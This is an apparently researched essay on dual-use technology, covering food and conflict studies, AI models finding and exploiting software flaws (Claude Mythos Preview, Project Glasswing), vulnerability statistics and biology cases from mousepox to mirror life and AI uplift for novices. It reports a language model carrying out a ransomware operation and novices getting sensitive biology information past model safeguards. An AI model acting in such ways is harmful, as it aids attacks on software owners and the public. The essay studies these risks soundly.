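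They found that potatoes reduced conflict. A square with suitability one standard deviation higher had 1.74 fewer conflict incidents per half-century after 1700 than it otherwise would have had. (An incident is a battle in a given calendar year, so one long battle can count several times.) That is a large effect, since the average square had only 1.79 incidents per half-century, though a few had dozens. Conflicts also became less likely to start, with no clear change in how long they lasted. The difference between suitable and unsuitable squares appeared only after 1700 and then grew, as one would expect if potatoes were responsible.

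The estimate is less certain than the researchers' summary suggests. They call it significant at the 1% level, but their standard error implies that, if potatoes had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 1.6% of the time. The same standard error gives a 95% range from about 0.3 to 3.2 fewer incidents. Land that suits potatoes also tends to suit wheat (the correlation is 0.96), so after the researchers control for older crops, the result depends on fairly small differences between places.

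The fighting may also have simply moved to neighbouring squares. When the researchers account for how suitable those squares are for potatoes, the estimated effect of a square's own potatoes falls by a fifth and is no longer statistically significant. But with squares 800 kilometres across, the effect is significant whether or not they include the neighbours, which counts against a short-distance shift. To check whether the gradual movement of European warfare towards the south-east could explain the result, they also allow for latitude and longitude, which makes the estimate slightly larger.

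The researchers also left out sea battles and colonial battles, which made up more than a third of the 3,968 battles in their data. If potatoes helped European states to feed larger armies and navies for wars of conquest, this analysis wouldn't detect it. An earlier version from 2017, *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, attributed the result to a decline in civil conflicts. That explanation makes the finding more plausible, because potatoes grew in small garden plots and so helped the poorest people most, but less relevant to wars between states.

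### Food from abroad

A potato crop belongs, at least at first, to the person who digs it up, whereas food aid arrives by ship and lorry, often in countries where armed men control the roads. In *Aiding Conflict*, Nunn and Qian asked whether American food aid makes civil war more common. Wars cause hunger and hunger attracts aid, so a simple comparison of aid and conflict would be misleading. They needed a source of variation in aid that was unrelated to conditions in the recipient countries.

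Nunn and Qian used the American wheat harvest to study how food aid affects conflict. After a good harvest, the US government tended to buy up surplus wheat and ship more of it abroad, mostly to countries that regularly received aid. Nunn and Qian asked whether conflict increased more in regular recipients than in occasional ones after a large harvest. Weather in Kansas should affect a civil war in Africa only through the grain it produces. They concluded that extra food aid made civil conflicts more common and longer but had no effect on wars between states. In the working paper, they also found that aid caused new civil conflicts to begin, but in the version published in 2014, which covers 125 countries from 1971 to 2006, they reported no robust effect on the start of conflicts. This pattern would fit fighters stealing or taxing the food to sustain wars that began for other reasons.

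Christian and Barrett, in *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, argue that the method can't support this conclusion. Suppose that civil wars in regular recipients became more common until the early 1990s and then less common, for reasons unrelated to food, while occasional recipients changed little. If American wheat production rose and fell over roughly the same decades, regular recipients would appear to have more conflict after large harvests even if no grain had been shipped. Subtracting the average for each year doesn't solve the problem, because the rise and fall in conflict is larger in one group than in the other. With only about 35 years of data, two slow cycles can easily line up by chance.

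To test this, Christian and Barrett randomly reshuffled the data and ran simulations. They found that the method could make aid appear to increase conflict even when it had no effect or reduced it. The journal version, *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2024), extends the warning to other studies that combine a variable that changes over time with differences between countries. Christian and Barrett showed that Nunn and Qian's evidence doesn't establish that aid increases conflict, so aid could still prolong some civil wars and shorten others. The economist Marc Bellemare overstated their result when he summarised it as showing that US food aid does not cause conflict.

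The critique matters for the potato study too, although its researchers rely mainly on a single change around 1700 rather than on a harvest that rises and falls every few years. Anything else that changed after 1700 and mattered more in potato-growing areas could still skew their results. Their checks on geography and on trends before 1700 make this less likely but can't rule it out.

If both findings are right, the obvious explanation is that armed men could take aid more easily than potatoes. Iyigun and colleagues cite historians who argue that soldiers could seize standing grain more readily than a crop that grows underground. Frederick the Great of Prussia reportedly learned the potato's value in the 1740s, when he saw that it kept peasants alive while armies plundered the countryside. The protection was only partial, because hungry soldiers did dig up potatoes. Some writers think potatoes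 helped prolong the 1778–1779 war between Prussia and Austria, which became known as the Potato War.

Because the aid result is in doubt, these two studies cannot show that control over food determines whether it supports peace or war. The German government's allocation of ammonia and the American attempt to starve the Viet Cong are better evidence that control matters. An American embassy review in 1968 estimated that civilians had grown 90% of the crops that spraying destroyed the year before. About 2,400 interviews with Vietnamese people who knew how the guerrillas operated suggested that the Viet Cong continued to feed themselves while the peasants went short of food.

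## How have better programming tools helped attackers?

When anyone can copy a programming tool, nobody can ration it the way a wartime government can ration ammonia. People who write malicious software (malware) therefore use much the same tools as other programmers.

### Languages, compilers and libraries

Computers run long lists of very simple instructions, which are tedious for people to write. A programming language lets people write instructions in a more readable form, and a program called a compiler translates them for the machine. Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common jobs, save programmers from writing everything themselves. These tools save labour whatever the finished program is for.

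Until the mid-1990s, most virus writers worked in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Microsoft Word came with a much simpler language, meant to help office workers automate chores such as formatting letters. In 1995 someone used it to write Concept, a virus that spread through Word documents, and thousands of similar viruses followed.

Encryption libraries have helped ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Some gangs designed their own encryption and made mistakes that let defenders recover the files without paying. In February 2022, South Korean researchers showed how to recover most of the master key used by Hive, a gang that had attacked hospitals. Within months, Hive had rewritten its software in Rust, a newer language, and switched to standard encryption methods. Microsoft's analysts thought Rust's range of encryption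 libraries was part of the attraction. Nobody could have given banks good encryption libraries without also making them available to Hive. The new software still didn't protect the gang from the FBI, whose agents got inside its network that July and passed the keys to victims.

AI models that write code continue this pattern. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews misuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It finds that attackers mostly use the models to speed up ordinary work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing deceptive emails, and rarely to invent new kinds of attack. But it also mentions the first documented case of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, in July 2026. Beginners gain more from these models than experienced gangs, who could probably have managed with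 worse tools. Anthropic has said that language models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors".

### Memory safety

Some improvements in programming languages help defenders much more than attackers, and memory safety is the best example. In the older languages C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves. If a program sets aside room for ten names and then receives eleven, it may write the last one over other data, and an attacker can sometimes use that mistake to take control. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Python and Rust, prevent nearly all such errors. Some check each access to memory while the program runs, and Rust's compiler also rejects much of the suspect code before the program runs.

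Microsoft and Google have each estimated that about 70% of the serious flaws in products such as Windows and Chrome were memory errors. Google then began writing more new Android code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

The Hive ransomware also got memory safety when it moved to Rust, but it probably didn't benefit much. Memory safety removes a common way of breaking into software, and few people try to break into malware. A bank benefits more because its software has to withstand attacks from anyone trying to steal its money.

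Memory safety has limits. Much important software is still in C or C++, and replacing it will take many years. Programs that deal directly with hardware also have to switch off the protection in places. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that their AI model found a memory error in a program written in a memory-safe language, at a point where the program handled memory directly. The model couldn't turn the error into a working attack. Memory safety also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

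### Fuzzers

A fuzzer finds bugs by feeding a program huge amounts of random or slightly damaged input and waiting for it to crash. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, got the idea in 1988, when a thunderstorm put noise on the telephone line he was using to reach a computer. The stray characters crashed programs that should have rejected them. He asked his students to feed random characters to the standard utilities of the Unix operating system, and at least a quarter of the utilities crashed on every version they tested.

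Purely random input seldom gets past a program's first checks, so later fuzzers don't rely on chance alone. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, records which parts of the program each input reaches. It saves any input that reaches a new part and modifies it to make more inputs. Anyone could download AFL and run it on other people's software as well as their own.

According to Carlini and colleagues, when fuzzers were first widely used, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But software makers adopted them too. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a memory error that exposed private data on a large share of the web's secure servers. Two years later, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on important open-source programs. By May 2025, Google credited the service with helping to find and fix more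 than 13,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker might be able to use.

The Anthropic team expects language models to follow the same course as fuzzers and eventually to help defenders more than attackers. The precedent is encouraging but not very close. Happe and colleagues point out that a fuzzer's findings are not attacks in themselves. A fuzzer produces a crash, and someone with considerable skill still has to work out whether the crash can be used to break in. Metasploit, a toolkit first released in 2003, spared its users that work by packaging ready-made attacks, but only those that somebody had already written and added to its collection. A tool that could both find new flaws and write the attacks would have neither limitation.

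### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a model with both abilities on 7 April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, but it turned out to be unusually good at computer security. Carlini and colleagues report that when a user told it to, it could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. (An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't allow.)

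The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed very heavily, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer had missed, although the team thought it would be hard to exploit.

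The model's help to beginners may matter more. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They gained more from AI than the novices in the biology trial did, presumably because this task required no manual work.

A test on Firefox gives the clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Opus 4.6 was far worse at exploiting flaws. When Anthropic had it try to exploit those it had found in one component of Firefox, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with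 Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Nobody could have used these to take over an up-to-date copy of Firefox, because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws and a browser has other layers of protection. But the results show that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at a task that used to require a specialist.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in breaking into test systems, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

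The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The chain model from earlier suggests how much defenders might matter. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten. Defenders who lowered that to 90% would cut its chance of finishing to about 3%.

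### Did Anthropic train it to attack?

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They say the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at fixing flaws. This is plausible because finding and exploiting a flaw is much like ordinary debugging. In both, the programmer reads code, guesses where it might go wrong, tests the guess and tries again. If this account is right, a company that makes its programming assistant much better at coding will also make it better at attacking software, even if it doesn't intend to.

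At least one AI researcher outside the company suspected instead that Anthropic had trained the model directly on cyberattacks. The model's scores had risen much more on security tests than on most others, as one would expect from targeted training. Attacks also suit that kind of training, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. But the researcher had no inside information, and Anthropic's statement is fairly clear. The word "explicitly" still leaves open the possibility that the model learned these skills indirectly, since general programming exercises could teach it much of what an attacker needs.

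The disagreement affects what developers could do. If the skills come with general ability, a developer can't keep them out by leaving attacks out of the training. If they come from targeted training, a careful developer could skip that training, but a less careful one might be able to add it to an existing model. Either way, there is little reason to expect that only a few models will have these skills for long.

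Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises a separate doubt about which skill had improved. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. With that much computing, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

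Results from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, support this suspicion. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. When Mythos Preview examined the code, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Better exploit writing helps defenders as well as attackers. A model that can write an exploit for a suspected flaw has shown that the flaw is real, which saves the people fixing it a good deal of checking. Epoch AI thinks this may be why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms in general than earlier models. However, only one of the tests Epoch AI collected was specifically about defence, and the Firefox comparison measured only exploits. The claim that the same progress improved patching is reasonable, but much less measurement supports it.

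### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers instead of putting it on general sale. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but thought attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies released such models carelessly.

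Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and Anthropic was admitting more organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged the project with another programme for security researchers and offered three levels of access.

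OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same April. It did about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, and sceptics pointed out that no disaster had followed. Epoch AI replied that the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better at writing exploits. That version also finished a second AISI simulation, which involved industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed. GPT-5.5's release is therefore only weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the stronger model to everyone.

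### More flaws, and more of them exploited

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI. This doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year, since some of the flaws were decades old. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that cataloguers were clearing backlogs and that there was simply more software to examine. (A CVE is an entry in the main public catalogue of flaws.)

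Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, cites VulnCheck's finding that the fraction has stayed near 1.4%. But the total number of known flaws has doubled, so the same fraction now means twice as many exploited flaws. The catalogue held 48,150 flaws for 2025, and 1.4% of that is about 670. VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November.

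Google's researchers use a much narrower count and found a smaller rise. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that they counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Neither count measures harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

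Attackers seem to exploit flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* gives a rate of 1.3% for both. VulnCheck's review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found a lower rate for flaws it could credit to Anthropic, with only two of the 442 published flaws exploited. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But Anthropic was trying to find flaws before attackers did, so a low number could also mean that the project was working. The number is also weak evidence of what attackers would have done with the model themselves.

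Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck's figures in KIberblick, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that already had a fix. Anyone who compares the old version of a program with the new one can see what the maker changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. The researchers think AI may be making that comparison easier. A fix can therefore put people who haven't installed it at greater risk for a while. Installing fixes takes work, and there are now many to install. Oracle's July update alone dealt with 1,449 vulnerabilities, according to Carrier Management (2026).

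### Why did the fixes lag?

Finding flaws has been much quicker than fixing them. At the start of November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to VulnCheck's count (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

Those numbers make the project look somewhat worse than it was. On the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an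 advertisement for its own products.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is large even by Anthropic's count. Coopersmith (2026), in a message to a security mailing list titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for 22 May, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. By November, the fixed share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

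Much of the delay comes from checking what the models find. By November they had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those to be real, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and it has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

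In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner that sends them its findings directly, which moves much of the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he and his colleagues had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet decided on nine. Because so many people were sending AI-assisted reports, curl has since late October asked them to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them but attackers can also read about them.

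## What does biology show?

A company that learns of a flaw in its software can usually fix it before telling anyone else. Biologists who discover how to make a virus more dangerous can't do the same, because a new vaccine takes months or years to develop and longer to reach everyone who needs it. They also can't take back a published result. So the main disputes about dual-use biology have been over whether to do certain experiments at all and whether to publish the results.

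### Why do medicine and weapons need the same knowledge?

To design a vaccine, researchers need to know how a germ enters the body, which parts of it the immune system recognises and how it might change to escape. To weaken a virus for a live vaccine, they need to know what makes it dangerous. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs much of the same knowledge. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while secretly developing the virus as a weapon.

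The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with this overlap by restricting uses. A state may keep a dangerous germ for vaccine research, in amounts the research justifies, but may not keep it for weapons. This rule protects medicine but makes cheating hard to detect, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant may look alike and the treaty has no inspectors.

### A contraceptive for mice

Mice periodically overrun Australian grain farms. In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra wanted to control them with a virus that would make them infertile. The team worked with mousepox, which doesn't infect people. A change meant to make the contraceptive work better made the virus far deadlier. It killed mice of a breed that normally survives mousepox, including some the team had vaccinated.

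Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeated the vaccine. Nobody had a formal procedure for deciding whether to publish such a result. The researchers consulted Australian officials and decided to go ahead, and the *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001. No attack based on it is publicly known.

Later that year two other Canberra virologists argued that earlier published experiments had made the result predictable. If they were right, withholding the paper would have kept little from experts in the field. It might have kept more from everyone else, because the paper and its press coverage drew attention to a danger that few people had noticed.

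### What did the Fink report recommend?

Mousepox became a leading example in the National Academy of Sciences report that described the "dual-use dilemma". The Academy released the report in October 2003 and published it as a book in 2004. People usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink.

The committee wanted scientists to do most of the policing themselves. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a germ spread more easily. The local committees that already checked the safety of genetic engineering would review these experiments first and refer the hardest cases to a national committee. Scientists and journals would decide what to publish. The committee also asked for a national advisory board, training for biologists in the risks of misuse,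 closer contact between biologists and security agencies, and common rules across countries. It mostly relied on laws Congress had already passed to control physical access to dangerous germs.

Reviewing plans in advance works best when researchers can predict their results. Jackson and Ramshaw weren't trying to make a deadlier virus, so a reviewer might well have approved their experiment. Journals could still have considered the risk before publication, but by then the researchers would have known the result and could have shared it.

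The US government set up the advisory board in 2004 but did not require federally funded institutions to review a list of worrying experiments until years later.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The new board faced its first difficult case soon after it started work. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people, and nobody knew why that strain was so deadly. Jeffery Taubenberger's group spent about a decade piecing together the virus's genetic code from tissue preserved since the pandemic. Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then recreated the live virus. They hoped to learn which features made it so dangerous, so that health agencies could recognise a similar threat and drug makers could prepare for it.

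Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory or that someone else would recreate it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". Days before *Science* was due to print Tumpey's paper in October 2005, US officials asked the advisory board to review it. The board had no power to stop the paper. It voted unanimously for publication and asked for a passage explaining the benefits and the safety precautions. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, wrote afterwards that officials could not forbid the publication of unclassified research merely because they considered it sensitive.

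The virus has not caused an outbreak since. In 2010 researchers reported that the vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus, which suggests that many people now have some immunity as well. That is reassuring, but the board couldn't have known it in 2005. The genome is still public, and the decision to publish it could still prove a mistake for as long as anyone can use it.

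### The H5N1 papers

Unlike the researchers who recreated the 1918 virus, two teams in 2011 made influenza viruses that, as far as anyone knew, had never existed. H5N1 bird flu had killed nearly 60% of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, although doctors had probably missed milder cases. It rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, and which changes health agencies should look for in wild strains. Each team made a virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza.

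This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a germ in ways that increase its ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Critics worried about an accident as well as misuse. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta that September.

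In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. Officials looked for a way to send the full papers only to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but couldn't find one that worked. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full, after a delay. The next month the board examined revised versions and changed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers showed more clearly that the viruses were less deadly than many people had assumed, since ferrets that caught them through the air had survived.

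Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of dual-use technology. He applied under protest and got the licence. Both papers had appeared in full by June. The pause lasted until January 2013, and a month later the US government published new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other germs and toxins, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

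Scientists still disagree about how useful the experiments are. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked samples for mutations that this kind of research had linked to spread among mammals. That is some evidence for Fouchier and Kawaoka's case, although finding such a mutation doesn't show whether a pandemic will follow. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued that scientists could learn much of what they need from safer experiments. If he is right, gain-of-function work adds risk for only a small additional benefit.

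### US policy in late 2026

American rules became stricter in several steps. In 2012 the government told its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if the research might have any of seven effects, and in 2014 it extended similar duties to universities. That October it paused funding for some gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review process. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 120 days, but the White House missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a former adviser who had reviewed drafts and saw no practical reason for the delay.

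The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with a germ or toxin counts as such research if it could seriously harm society and it aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 rules, and several resemble items on the Fink committee's list. The Fink committee wanted reviewers to consider such experiments case by case, but the new policy prohibits funding for them. It also no longer limits the rules to a list of named germs.

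Research that could lead to one of the outcomes may still get funding if a new federal review body agrees that it doesn't meet the definition of "dangerous". The policy gives that body 90 days for an ordinary review and 30 days for an urgent one. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Fouchier and Kawaoka would almost certainly not get federal money for their experiments today, because greater transmissibility and a wider range of hosts are on the list. The list also includes reconstituting an extinct germ, so the 1918 project would probably be refused funding too. Mousepox is harder to classify. If researchers got a similar surprise now, they would have to stop as soon as they thought the work might meet the definition, and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule covers results that advance review can't predict, but only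 if the researchers recognise what they have found.

The line between "dangerous" and merely "potential" cases is not very clear. The policy bans "dangerous" cases outright, but under a footnote to the definition, possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long favoured tighter controls, said agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. However, the policy explicitly permits developing essential medical products.

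Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation.

The policy is not yet fully in effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, lists a June 2025 order on terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and reported that projects NIH had flagged would stay paused until NIH issued its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance and another gives them 180, which adds to the uncertainty. The 180-day deadline falls in January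 2027.

### Mirror life

The same policy prohibits federal funding for mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules and hope to use them as drugs, because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Some biologists wanted to go further and build a whole mirror cell, which they thought might produce such molecules cheaply and help explain how life began. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them, but she changed course after studying the risks.

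In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes the group's fear for living things in general. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules and might not recognise the mirror forms. Viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably fail to infect them, and many predators couldn't digest them. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. The property that makes a mirror drug last longer in the body would also make a mirror infection harder to clear, which is close to another case of Nielsen's dial.

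The group asked funders not to support work towards mirror bacteria but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. This goal was easier to give up than influenza research would have been, because chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror cells and no company was selling the technology. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, which leaves time to agree on rules before anyone has much to lose from them.

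Most people in the field seem to accept the main recommendation. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed with that statement. Some scientists are less sure about the danger because they doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food it could use, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Those who issued the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that others might not be needed.

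The main argument in 2025 and 2026 was about where research on mirror life should stop. A mirror cell would need many parts, several of which would be useful to drug makers on their own. An early limit would add a margin of safety but stop some useful chemistry, while a later one would let researchers do most of the work toward a mirror cell before anyone objected. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, argued in 2025 against halting that work. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that other scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

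The American policy doesn't settle this argument. It mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, and it doesn't bind private laboratories or other countries. The scientists' statement binds nobody, but it has probably changed the goals of some of the few people able to do this work. That may be enough to prevent a mirror cell from being built while there are so few of them. If better general tools made the work much easier, a single group that disagreed with the statement could build one.

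### How much does AI help novices?

AI is one tool that might make such projects easier, and companies have already acted on the possibility that it could help people build more familiar biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This standard is cautious because companies don't have to show that a model helps before adding safeguards, and a small test can seldom rule help out.

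Two larger studies from 2026 give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who couldn't (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), which is the fourfold gain that Chan and colleagues cite. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered without AI.

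The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices may have taken longer. Only part of the study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Still, the gain is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so people who learn to use the models better could gain more. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

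Laboratory work in biology takes practical skill as well as correct information, and a lack of that skill was part of why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues tested the models with their safety filters switched off, so refusals can't explain the weak result. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and participants couldn't always spot them. Over the course of the trial, belief that AI was useful fell among participants who had it and rose among those who didn't.

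AI may have helped more with the simpler work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. If AI had no effect, a gap in success rates at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, 80% to 63%. But the people who kept attending may differ between the two groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everybody.

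The two studies are compatible, because language models can greatly improve a novice's answers while helping much less with the same person's lab work, at least within eight weeks. Both studies used models from 2025. Models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the results are probably better treated as a lower bound on what AI can now add than as an estimate.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

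Language models learn mostly from human writing, but some AI models learn from DNA. The Arc Institute in California and its partners released one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025. They trained it to predict the next letter in a genetic sequence, using about nine trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other living things. It can estimate whether a change in a human gene is likely to cause disease, and it can write new sequences that resemble natural ones.

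Evo 2's developers deliberately left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. When the team tested Evo 2 on these viruses, it performed poorly, as intended. The training data did include viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025 researchers reported using Evo models to design several working viruses that infect bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

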